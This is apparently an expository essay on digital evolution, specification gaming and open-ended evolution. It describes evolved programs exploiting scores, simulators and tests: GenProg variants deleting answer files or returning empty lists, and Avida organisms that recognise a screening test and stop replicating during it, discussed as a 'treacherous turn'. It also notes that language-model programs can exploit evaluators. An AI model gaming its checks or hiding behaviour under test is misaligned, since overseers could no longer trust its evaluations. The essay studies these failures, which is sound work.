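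The first version of Hayek, which Baum described in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), had this difficulty. Its agents were simple condition-action rules, and it solved large Blocks World problems only when it received extra rewards for partial progress.

Baum and Durdanovic reply that agents can avoid much of the problem if their language lets them calculate bids from the state of the task. In the later version, most agents' bids rose with the number of correctly placed blocks. A few agents specialised in clearing away wrong blocks, and their bids included a small fixed amount. At the start, when few blocks were correct, the other agents bid so little that a clearing agent could win without a high bid and do the urgent step first. It could then sell at a profit, because clearing the stack allowed other agents to add correct blocks and raise the price. A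 further version, with a more general language, learned a program that could solve any Blocks World problem of this type.

This reply is convincing for Blocks World, where an agent that can count correct blocks can easily estimate the value of a position, but less convincing for tasks where progress is hard to measure. On Rubik's Cube, Hayek improved for a few days and then stopped under each of several reward schemes. The team thought it stopped because it became harder to find moves that helped without undoing earlier progress, so the payment rules may not have been the cause.

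Baum and Durdanovic also tried paying agents for creating other useful agents. Some agents specialised in writing or modifying others and received a share of the profits their creations made. After a week, this system performed 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that replaced each new creation with a random mutant. But it did no better than the simpler version of Hayek, because creating agents this way took so much computing.

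Hayek has no unpaid help like the donations in Avida. An agent that spent 5 units to give another 50 would become poorer with every donation. The exchange could still happen if the recipient paid between 5 and 50 units for the help. Charging is much harder when one action benefits many agents at once, as in a public goods game. Hayek avoids this difficulty by selling the whole task to one owner at a time, so two agents can never work on it simultaneously.

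## Exploits of the score, the simulator and the test

Eurisko's heuristic H59 raised its score by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries. Most exploits in digital evolution don't depend on anyone else's work. They rely on a fault in one of three places:

- The score may reward the wrong thing. If a robot scores by the distance it covers, falling over earns points, even in a perfectly accurate simulation.
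- The simulator may get the world wrong. A creature that gains energy from calculation errors could not swim that way in real water.
- The test may differ from the conditions in which candidates normally live or work. A program can then pass by behaving unusually during the test, or because the test happens to miss what it usually does.

Lehman and colleagues group their stories differently. They class faults in the score and most faults in the test as "misspecified fitness functions", and faults in the simulator as "unintended debugging". Separating the score from the test makes it clearer what the experimenter has to repair.

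### Where the cases come from

Lehman and colleagues used digital evolution mailing lists to ask for anecdotes. They received 90 submissions and published 32 stories, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The contributors of those stories became co-authors. The collection is a good source on how exploits work because its accounts come from people who ran the experiments and could inspect the code.

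"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" is a poor source on how often exploits happen, because nobody counted the experiments in which nothing went wrong. Suppose each of the 90 submissions came from a different experiment. If the people who received the call for stories had run 200 experiments, 45 per cent of them produced a story. If they had run 10,000, fewer than 1 per cent did. Many of the 32 stories in the paper describe valid solutions that surprised the experimenters, or resemblances to biology, rather than exploits.

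Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix the fault, repeat the experiment and report only the final version. Their collection cannot establish their conclusion that surprise in digital evolution is common, though it may well be true. The survey of researchers they suggest would help, but it would still rely on what people remember and choose to report. A log of every run, with all exploits counted, would give a better estimate.

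### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, including both their bodies, made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that controlled their joints. A land creature's score was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

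Height raised the score because a taller tower moves farther when it falls. When a thin tower of height h topples about its foot, its centre moves h/2 sideways, which over ten seconds is an average speed of h/20 per second. A tower 4 metres tall would score 0.2 metres per second without moving a joint, and one 8 metres tall would score 0.4. A mutation that lengthens a block is enough to raise the score, whereas walking requires several joints to push at the right times.

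Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. He switched off its muscles and the friction with the ground until its centre of mass stopped sinking. This required some extra simulation for every creature, and any creature that needed its muscles to stand had to start collapsed on the ground. The fix worked well enough for crawling, hopping and walking to evolve. In a different contest, where two creatures competed for a cube, Sims used the same procedure and also made taller creatures start further away, but some still reached the cube by falling towards it.

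Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far from the ground the block that started lowest rose. This produced creatures with a heavy "head" on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Their scores were almost ten times better, although they never jumped.

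Krcah's second score failed because it kept measuring the height of the same block after the creature had turned upside down. A score based on the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment would have been close to zero for the somersault, because the head stays near the ground.

### Program repairs that passed without working

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs. It deletes, copies and rearranges pieces of a program's code, then scores each variant by running it on a set of test cases. Variants that pass more cases leave more offspring, and the search succeeds when one passes them all.

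Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes several repairs that passed the test cases without fixing the program. An early case was a web server that attackers could exploit through POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. GenProg had five test cases for normal behaviour, and its repair stopped the server from handling POST requests at all. After the team added a sixth test case, GenProg produced a good repair.

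MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. A better test would also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. That requirement is easy to add for sorting, but most programs can't have their correct behavior described completely in so few words.

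In another experiment, the scoring code compared each variant's output with the correct output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran. With no correct output to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that variant and all its competitors.

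Comparing an output with the correct answer is a sensible test, unlike the one the empty list exploited, but the answers were stored where the candidates could delete them. A single variant that deleted the files made every candidate's score meaningless. Because all the candidates then received the same score, the deletion did this damage without being favoured by selection. Lenat's solution for Eurisko, a protected level that the evolving programs cannot change, would prevent this if it covered the answers as well as the scoring code.

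Some failures came from limits the experimenters had added for safety. They restricted processor time to stop infinite loops, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. In another case, two pieces of testing software handled a program's exit code differently, so a program that always crashed counted as passing.

Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass any of the test cases. For example, an empty program would pass a test that only requires finishing within ten seconds, or one that only checks that a certain error message is absent. These checks take little effort, but they find only the simplest loopholes.

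According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs in all these cases. But each change closed only a particular loophole. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the general problem remains. Any set of test cases covers only part of what a program should do, so it is always possible to write a program that passes them and fails elsewhere. Extra test cases reduce the problem, but someone has to write them and every variant has to run them. Machine-learning tools for repairing code also rely on test cases, and programs written by language models can exploit flaws in their evaluators too.

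Deleting part of a program can be an acceptable repair. Le Goues and colleagues describe how GenProg repaired OpenLDAP, a directory server, by removing a faulty loop. The repaired program could handle request tags only up to 127, but OpenLDAP defines just 30, so users would never notice. GenProg also closed a security hole in a web server by disabling some text replacements. When the team replayed 12,000 recorded requests to the affected part of the server, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether such a deletion is an exploit depends on what users need, which the test cases may not cover.

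### Energy from calculation errors

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. The simplest rule for doing so, Euler's method, treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step of length Δt:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + vₙΔt

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + aₙΔt

where x is position, v is velocity and a is acceleration. This works well when little changes within a step. But if a body part swings back and forth quickly, the force on it changes before the step is over, and the rule ignores that change.

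A weight on a frictionless spring shows the effect. If the weight completes f swings a second, its acceleration is −ω²x, where ω = 2πf, and its energy E is proportional to v² + ω²x². Applying Euler's method for one step gives

Eₙ₊₁ = Eₙ(1 + ω²Δt²)

A real weight would keep the same energy, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. With one-millisecond steps, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy in one second. A weight that swings ten times a second has about 51 times its original energy after one second.

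Sims first used Euler's method to simulate his swimming creatures. Some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the resulting numerical errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The errors accumulated during fast movement, as they do for a weight on a spring, although muscles and water resistance make the creatures' motion more complicated.

The simulator Sims used for his published results estimated its error and shortened the time step when the error became too large. It had to calculate the forces several times per step instead of once, which slowed the runs substantially because simulating the creatures already took most of the computing time. With the exploits removed, the creatures evolved paddles, flippers and snake-like swimming.

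Sims also had to correct the collision code. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, an error threw the creature into the air, which earned it a high score for jumping. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes showing such "unexpected methods of cheating".

### Small bodies and long time steps

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, some of which acted as muscles. To save computing time, their simulator chose the length of its time step from the number of cells in the robot. It assumed that large bodies were less stable and gave them shorter steps. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, and they moved by vibrating:

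1. The long time step let the robot's lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
2. The simulator corrected this with an upward force.
3. The force gave the robot energy that its muscles had not supplied.
4. The robot bounced, sank into the ground again and gradually drifted forward.

If the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, a cell that has sunk to depth d gains ½kd² of energy. At a given speed, the depth is proportional to the length of the time step, so doubling the time step quadruples the energy. Because body size was heritable, selection could change the accuracy of the simulation.

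Cheney's team increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum body size and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Each change had a drawback. The minimum size ruled out very small robots, including any that might have moved without the exploit. The damping affected every robot's contact with the ground, and shorter time steps require more computing. Lehman and colleagues do not report that the vibrating robots returned, and they show other robots from the same system that crawl like inchworms or gallop like horses.

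Fixing one flaw in a simulator may not stop a search from exploiting others. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists supplied. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found arrangements that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. A model can be accurate for every arrangement that physicists normally consider and still give absurd results for the unusual ones that a search produces.

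Success that comes too easily can be a warning. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a ship. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the numbers rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does when one is added to 65,535. The simulator therefore calculated that the aircraft was under no stress.

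Avida had similar trouble early on. Chris Adami told O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that his team would leave the system running overnight and find that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction. He said getting to know the system perfectly was "the hard part for the next five years". *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes a later version of Sims's experiments, built with ready-made physics software, and also reports deficiencies in that software. Because these simulators were written independently, their faults are better evidence of a general problem than any single story.

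A result that relies on a software fault is not always clearly an exploit. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert* that found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points. The player scored nearly a million, compared with a previous record of about 24,000. This was a brilliant solution if the team wanted the highest possible score, but an exploit if it wanted a player that was good at the game as people know it.

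### Tests with predictable questions

The simplest faults in a test are patterns in its questions. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so that the networks could not inherit the answers, but some of the best networks ignored almost everything they sensed.

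The experimenters had alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by eating if the previous object was poison and refusing if it was food, without using any information about the current object. Randomizing the order took almost no effort and solved the problem, because the rule was then right only half the time.

A test can also cover too narrow a range of conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved electronic circuits on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. Lehman and colleagues count the circuit as a valid solution, which it was for that chip under those conditions. Evolving a circuit for general use would have required testing every candidate on several chips and at several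 temperatures, which takes much longer.

### Avida organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, wanted to study how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They can evolve to tolerate mutations better, but they can also evolve to replicate faster by performing tasks that Avida rewards with processor time. Ofria tried to prevent any increase in replication rate to study tolerance separately. The work became part of a study by Wilke and colleagues (2001), according to *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021).

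Ofria programmed Avida to screen every mutant:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused the population.
2. It ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, Avida deleted it. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

Replication rates were constant at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave organisms the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main population varied. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's numbers and stop replicating when they received them.

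An organism that does not replicate in the test has a measured replication rate of zero, which cannot exceed its parent's, so it passes the screen no matter how fast it replicates in the population. Descendants that inherit this behavior also pass, so they can accumulate improvements that the screen would remove from other lineages.

The response does not make an organism faster. It may have spread because it protected improvements that arose later, which would be another case of second-order selection, like the spread of Avida hosts that could easily switch tasks. It may also have arisen in organisms that already had an improvement. Lehman and colleagues do not trace the individual mutations, but recognizing the test could have been simple. A mutation could make copying depend on the result of a calculation with the input numbers. If the test's numbers gave a result that blocked copying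 and most other numbers did not, the organism would stop in the test and replicate almost normally elsewhere.

Ofria first tried to fix the test by drawing its numbers from the same random distribution as those in the population. This simple change removed the difference that the organisms had used to recognise the test. It helped, but replication rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. Random inputs make this easy, since an organism that performs a task only when an input is even, for example, performs it about half the time.

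### Why performing a task half the time pays

Suppose that performing a task every time would make an organism leave 20 per cent more offspring per generation. A mutant that performs it half the time gains 10 per cent on average. It also has a 50 per cent chance of performing the task in the test and being deleted. If its descendants are exact copies, Avida does not test them again. After n generations, the expected number of descendants, relative to an organism without the task, is

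(1 − 0.5)(1 + 0.1)ⁿ

This is 0.97 after seven generations and 1.07 after eight. Because the loss happens only once, the recurring gain outweighs it after eight generations.

More generally, if an organism performs the task with probability q and the full benefit is b, the expression is (1 − q)(1 + qb)ⁿ. With b still at 20 per cent:

| How often the organism performs the task | Chance of passing the screen | Gain per generation | Generations to repay the loss | Relative number of descendants after 30 generations |
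|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 90% | 2% | 6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 8 | 8.7 |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 14 | 14.3 |
| Always | 0% | 20% | Never | 0 |

These numbers are averages over many mutants. Each mutant is either deleted or survives, and one that survives has an advantage from its first generation. The test reduces the number of faster organisms that enter the population, but doesn't slow those that pass. In the long run, an organism that performs the task 90 per cent of the time does better than one that performs it half the time, even though nine out of ten mutants of the faster kind fail the test.

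Further mutations reduce the organism's gain, because each one triggers another test. Suppose that a tenth of all offspring carry a new, otherwise harmless mutation, and that the screen always compares them with the rate of an organism without the task. An organism that performs the task half the time then loses 5 per cent of its offspring to the screen in every generation. Its net gain falls to 4.5 per cent, and it takes 16 generations instead of eight to make up the original loss. If a fifth of all offspring carry new mutations, it never makes up the loss.

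This objection matters because Ofria was studying high mutation rates, but a larger benefit from the task would overcome it. If the task doubles the replication rate, an organism that performs it half the time still gains as long as fewer than two thirds of its offspring carry new mutations. The screen would also delete fewer of these mutant offspring if it compared each one with a parent that had performed the task when measured.

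Repeating the test would reduce the problem but not remove it. If Avida tested each mutant ten times and deleted any that performed the task even once, only one in 1,024 of the organisms that performed it half the time would pass. But an organism that performed the task 5 per cent of the time would pass in 60 per cent of cases. It would gain 1 per cent per generation and make up for the loss from deletions in 52 generations, if its descendants were exact copies.

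### Measuring organisms where they live

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the population itself. Avida eliminated any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because Avida now measured organisms in the same place where they performed tasks, the measurement included any benefit they gained from a task.

This repair succeeded, but it required more work than the original screen because Avida had to keep records for whole lineages and monitor living organisms instead of testing each mutant once. The repair probably also removed some organisms that were faster only because of favourable inputs.

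The evidence for this episode is Ofria's own account in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. He explains the sequence clearly but doesn't say how many populations evolved these responses or how long they took to do so. Richard Lenski told O'Neill about other Avida experiments with a similar screen, which tested every mutation before allowing it into the population, but he did not mention organisms evading the test. Repeating Ofria's original experiment many times, with fixed and then random inputs, would show how reliably the evasion evolves.

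### Whether "playing dead" is deception

Lehman and colleagues describe Ofria's organisms as "playing dead" before what amounted to a predator. Muehlhauser calls the case a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well during testing because it realises that this will get it released, and pursues its real goals later.

Muehlhauser's definition requires no such plan, only that a system learn to detect when people are testing or monitoring it, hide unwanted properties during that time, and show them otherwise. If evolution over generations counts as learning, the organisms that recognised the fixed inputs meet this definition. Those that performed a task half the time do not, because they detected nothing and behaved the same way in the test as in the population. They passed because one short test is a poor measure of a behaviour that occurs only half the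 time.

Biologists often describe signals as dishonest without assuming any intention. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved robots that had to find food and avoid poison, and could switch on a blue light. In some cases, robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors evolved to light up near poison. Lehman and colleagues compare this to dishonest signalling in nature. In this sense, a trait is deceptive if it spreads because it makes others respond as if something false were true. The organisms that stopped replicating fit this definition, because the test recorded a false rate and Avida kept them as a result.

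If deception requires an intention to create a false belief, these Avida organisms are not deceptive. Nothing suggests that they have any representation of the test, its purpose or the person who set it up. They inherit a response to certain numbers, much as other organisms inherit a response to light.

The two kinds of concealment also call for different precautions. The Avida organisms could evolve their response only because the same inputs recurred across tests while the screen kept deleting faster organisms that lacked the response. A test with different inputs would have measured their true replication rate. An agent that understands what tests are for could hold back in a test it has never seen, so changing the inputs would not be enough to expose it.

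## What open-ended evolution means, and whether any system has shown it

Exploits are one example of evolution producing something the system's designers did not plan. Many researchers in artificial life hope to build a system that never stops producing new things, a goal they call "open-ended evolution". *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* traces the phrase to papers from the 1990s by Lindgren and by Ray. In December 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* reported that there was still no full consensus on its definition.

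### What the definitions require

Ray wrote that synthetic life should evolve "structures or processes that were not designed-in or preconceived by the creator". The hyperparasite 0080gai meets this requirement. But the requirement depends on what the designer foresaw, and a system could meet it by producing one surprise and then evolving nothing new.

Ray also expected Tierra to have no limit on complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. But mutation and selection may never reach the complex programs that such an instruction set makes possible.

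At a 2015 workshop in York, researchers concluded that there are several kinds of open-ended evolution. *Open-Ended Evolution*, by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, lists the signs they discussed. A system might keep producing new adaptations, new kinds of entity or new ways of evolving, or its organisms or their interactions might keep growing more complex. The participants separated these signs from the mechanisms that might cause them, such as a large population. Later workshops added more cases. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) describes "semantic evolution", in which the meanings of tags on a website change as users combine them.

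Taylor and colleagues also distinguish quantitative from qualitative novelty. A new combination of Avida's nine logic tasks is quantitatively new, because anyone can list all the combinations in advance. An adaptation is qualitatively new if no list made in advance would include it.

Hughes and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. This excludes static on a screen, which keeps changing but teaches the observer nothing, and a ticking clock, which is easy to learn but never does anything new. The definition also covers systems that do not evolve, as does the broader use of the term in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024). The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another, since a series of new proofs may be learnable for a mathematician and look like noise to someone else.

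### Measuring evolutionary activity

A third approach looks for evolution in a system's large-scale behaviour, without relying on the designer's expectations or an observer's understanding. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) proposed this approach. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) developed it into a test based on how long innovations last.

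The experimenter first chooses what to count, for example genotypes, and gives each one a counter that rises by one for every time step in which it exists. In this small example, five genotypes appear over six steps:

| Genotype | Steps when present | Counter at step 4 | Counter at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1–4 | 4 | – |
| Q | 2–6 | 3 | 5 |
| R | 3 | – | – |
| S | 4–6 | 1 | 3 |
| T | 6 | – | 1 |

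The test uses three statistics:

- Diversity is the number of genotypes present, which is 3 at both steps.
- Mean activity is the sum of the counters divided by diversity. It is 8/3, or about 2.7, at step 4 and 9/3, or 3, at step 6.
- New activity counts only genotypes that have just lasted long enough to suggest that they are useful. If that takes three steps, only Q counts at step 4 and only S at step 6. Dividing their counters by diversity gives 3/3, or 1, each time.

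A genotype can also last by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore compare the run with a "neutral shadow", in which births and deaths happen at the same times but the organisms that reproduce or die are chosen at random. The threshold for new activity is the age at which a counter is equally likely to have come from either run. They also subtract the shadow's mean activity from the real one. If the shadow's mean were 2 at both steps, the adjusted means in the example would be about 0.7 and 1.

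Bedau and colleagues call evolution unbounded if new activity stays positive and diversity keeps growing. If the example continued as it began, with new genotypes replacing old ones but never more than three present at a time, its evolution would be bounded.

Their formal definition of "unbounded" requires the quantity to grow at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew as the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would rise from 10 after 100 steps to 100 after 10,000 and never stop rising. No finite run can show what happens in the limit, so Taylor and colleagues suggest fitting curves to the data and checking whether the best fit has a ceiling.

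The statistics also miss some of what people mean by open-endedness. The experimenter must choose the components in advance, so a new kind of component may go uncounted. Mean activity can rise simply because an old genotype persists. Selection for ever longer strings of bits would produce new adaptive traits forever, but they would not be interesting. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) recommends the test but notes that the results cannot show whether new traits build on earlier ones.

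### Stasis, change and death in Tierra

Ray's longest runs lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions. Their settings favoured neither short nor long programs and let searches extend 10,000 instructions.

Programs 80 to 89 instructions long dominated for the first 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within one or two million executed instructions. These communities also alternated between long periods in which one or two lengths dominated and bursts of rapid change. In the most chaotic bursts, many programs could reproduce, but none produced offspring that matched even its own length. Ray compared the pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

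Two communities died after long periods. In one, the last few programs able to reproduce had only sterile offspring. Both died shortly after the dominant program length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, although the mutation rate had not changed. Even without background mutations, Ray's usual rates of copying error would let a program of 1,400 instructions copy itself perfectly only 25 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for the ancestor. Ray suggested that the genomes had "melted". A third community died when he raised the mutation rate sharply.

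One run of Tierra, lasting 2.56 billion instructions, produced programs of 1,180 different lengths, of which 367 reached populations of at least five. A new length is not necessarily a new adaptation, however. Taylor and colleagues report that every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral, meaning that they neither helped nor harmed the programs that carried them.

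### What later measurements found

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, measured whether Tierra's longer programs were also more complex. He defined complexity as the amount of code that matters to a program's behaviour. If N programs of length ℓ behave identically, the complexity of each, in instructions, is roughly

C = ℓ − log₃₂ N

because Tierra has 32 instructions. If 20 of a program's 80 instructions could be anything without changing its behaviour, N is 32²⁰ and C is 60. Standish judged two programs to behave identically if they had the same effects in pairwise contests with other programs.

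During a run of six billion instructions, program length rose from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. Standish estimated the complexity of 26 representative programs, and none exceeded that of Ray's ancestor, which was about 70. A program of 397 instructions had an estimated complexity of only 34. The extra length therefore added little that affected behaviour, at least in encounters between two programs.

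Sources disagree on whether anyone has applied the activity test to Tierra. Standish says in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that Bedau did so and found no unbounded evolution. Taylor and colleagues say that the system tested was Evita, "but not Tierra itself". Their account is more reliable because Bedau helped to write it. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems and in the Biosphere* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) describes Evita as similar to Tierra but designed to prevent parasitism. It reports no long-term rise in Evita's activity, but that is weak evidence about a system where parasites are possible.

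Whether Avida shows open-ended evolution depends on the environment and the measure used. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues tracked lineages that lasted for many generations. They measured complexity by replacing each instruction with a blank one and counting how many replacements reduced fitness. Without logic tasks, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as selection favoured simpler, more efficient code. With nine logic tasks, it was still rising when the runs ended. But novelty gradually declined, and diversity stayed low in both environments. A list of nine tasks also limits how long new abilities can keep appearing.

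At least two artificial systems have passed the activity test. The first was Geb, in which agents controlled by neural networks evolved behaviours such as following, fighting and fleeing. According to Channon, who built Geb, only families of organisms in the fossil record had passed before. Pichler's computational ecosystem passed later, though Taylor and colleagues knew of no attempt to apply Channon's stricter version of the test to it. Geb's result is hard to interpret because its behaviours became harder to recognise by eye over time. Channon called for evidence of long sequences of evolved behaviours, which no system had conclusively shown.

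Even life on Earth is an imperfect benchmark. Recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which makes diversity appear to have grown faster than it did. Standish also estimated that splitting one supercontinent into six equal continents could by itself have multiplied diversity by about 3.5, because species on separate continents evolve independently.

Geb therefore passes the activity test for unbounded evolution, but no artificial system has clearly matched nature's continuing growth in both complexity and diversity. Dolson and colleagues regard open-endedness as a matter of degree and think nobody is close to a fully open-ended system.

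### Searches that use AI

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) automates the search for interesting artificial worlds in Flow-Lenia, a grid of cells whose states vary continuously. The paper nevertheless reports that most artificial evolutionary systems plateau in complexity.

A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses, could act as the observer in such a search, comparing images from thousands of simulated worlds and selecting those that keep changing in new ways. People would not have to watch every run, and the search might find worlds they would have missed.

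It would not by itself establish open-ended evolution. An image can look new to the model although nothing in the world has reproduced or adapted. The novelty may also come from the search, which can find a thousand different worlds without any one of them continuing to produce new things. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about novelty search, which produces novelty by design because it selects individuals for being different. To show open-ended evolution, someone would have to run a world found this way without further selection by the model and show that its adaptations keep accumulating.

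Another proposal is to populate a digital world with language-model agents. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that these agents could write tools, share them and build on one another's work, expanding the range of possible actions themselves. This suggests that researchers could observe open-endedness directly by tracking how each tool spreads and how other agents modify it. The paper identifies a possible mechanism but does not measure how long it would keep producing novelty.

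### Whether exploitation drives open-endedness

Ray attributed much of Tierra's evolution to programs exploiting each other. Each program was part of the others' environment, so parasites created an opportunity for hyperparasites, and the social programs that followed created one for cheaters.

Evita lacked such interactions. Its programs could affect one another only by reproducing and taking up space, so every significant adaptation changed how long a program took to copy itself.

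Exploitation was not enough to keep Tierra evolving forever. But the long runs are a weak test of Ray's claim, because their settings removed most of the advantage of short parasites. A run of several billion instructions under settings that favour short programs would test it better.

Organisms can also create opportunities for one another without exploitation. In Chromaria, a simulated world built by Soros and Stanley, coloured agents must find a place that matches their colour before they can reproduce. Agents that settle change the colours that later agents encounter. Dolson and colleagues report that Soros removed three features of this world in separate experiments, including new types' ability to create new ways to qualify for reproduction. Change and novelty depended on all three. *On the Constructive Power of Ecology in Open-Ended Evolving Systems* (Dolson, 2019) likewise attributes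 diversification to feedback from ecological interactions in general, not only from exploitation.

Nathaniel Virgo went further at the York workshop and suggested that open-endedness might not need ecology. A large space of possible designs might be enough if small changes led to many different and increasingly complex solutions. Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* offers only some support. The bacteria's fitness has risen along a curve with no upper limit for tens of thousands of generations in a simple laboratory environment, but in some populations the bacteria evolved to feed on each other's waste products, which is an ecological interaction.

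### The dilemma of closing loopholes

If interactions are a major source of novelty, a designer who wants novelty must allow interactions that nobody has checked. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. A world with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while one with 40 has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Some combinations may lead to new ways of life, and others to exploits, as when Sims's swimming creatures used calculation errors to propel themselves.

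A designer who forbade every unchecked interaction might end open-ended evolution by Ray's definition, because only effects the designer had already considered could occur. This is less clear under other definitions, because checking the rules of a world is much easier than predicting everything that can happen under them. The rules of chess, for example, are fixed and fully known, yet players keep finding new strategies.

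The strongest reply to the dilemma is that a designer can block some interactions without losing the valuable kind of novelty. Ray prevented Tierra's programs from overwriting each other, which he compared to giving them a cell membrane. In simulations without such protection, programs could destroy one another on contact. The restriction probably helped parasites evolve, since they needed hosts whose code stayed intact. Tierra's whole ecology developed within the limits of a virtual computer. Sims's creatures also still evolved new ways of swimming after he repaired his simulator.

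Designers cannot easily know in advance which restrictions are harmless. A ban on executing a neighbour's code might have seemed as reasonable to Ray as the ban on overwriting it, but it would have prevented the parasites and everything that evolved in response to them. Designers could test restrictions by running the same world many times, blocking a different interaction in each set of runs and measuring the effect on novelty and complexity, much as Soros did in Chromaria. Interactions that contribute little could then stay blocked, leaving fewer to monitor.

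## Language models as replicators and as sources of mutation

In Tierra and Avida, random errors supplied the variation. A language model can take part in evolution either as a replicator, producing further models that differ slightly from it, or as a source of mutation, rewriting other programs without changing itself.

### Models that train their own offspring

Hintze tested the first possibility with models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Each model's genome is a text. A fixed environment runs the text as a program, which trains a new model to write out the same text. The environment then samples the new model's output one character at a time from the probabilities the model assigns, which occasionally produces a wrong character. These errors are the mutations. The model does not choose them for their effects, so they are as blind as Tierra's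 flipped bits.

In a first test, Hintze drew 20 offspring from one model in each of three generations. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. The other 17 offspring failed to reproduce, since almost any change breaks ordinary program code. To show that mutations could be inherited, Hintze added text that the computer copies but never executes. A mutant with one altered word in this text passed the change to all 20 of its children.

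### Selection under a fixed budget

For a test of selection, Hintze used an ancestor in which many mutations changed how well the model trained instead of breaking it. Each of the 100 organisms in a generation received the same computing budget B. It spent C on its own training and R on each offspring, so the number of offspring was

k = ⌊(B − C)/R⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. An organism whose training used up the budget had none. Hintze set B at 40 and R at 1, in trillions of arithmetic operations. The ancestor's training cost 15.6, which left 24.4, enough for 24 offspring. The environment then drew the next 100 organisms at random from everyone's offspring.

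The ancestor was designed to be poor at copying. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies, or about 1.3 out of 24. After 16 generations, the average was 92 per cent. If errors occur independently at each of the genome's 2,750 characters, the error rate fell from one in about 950 characters to one in about 33,000.

Two mutations explain the improvement. The first made training use more resources, so its carrier had 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies, while the ancestor had only two. The second reduced the resources needed and raised the number of exact copies to 21 out of 25 offspring. In the last generation, all 88 organisms that could reproduce descended from the ancestor through both mutations. The population had nearly died out earlier, with only 7 to 12 viable organisms in each of generations 1 to 3. The result comes from a single population, so it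 shows that selection can improve such a replicator but not how reliably.

### The sterile mutant

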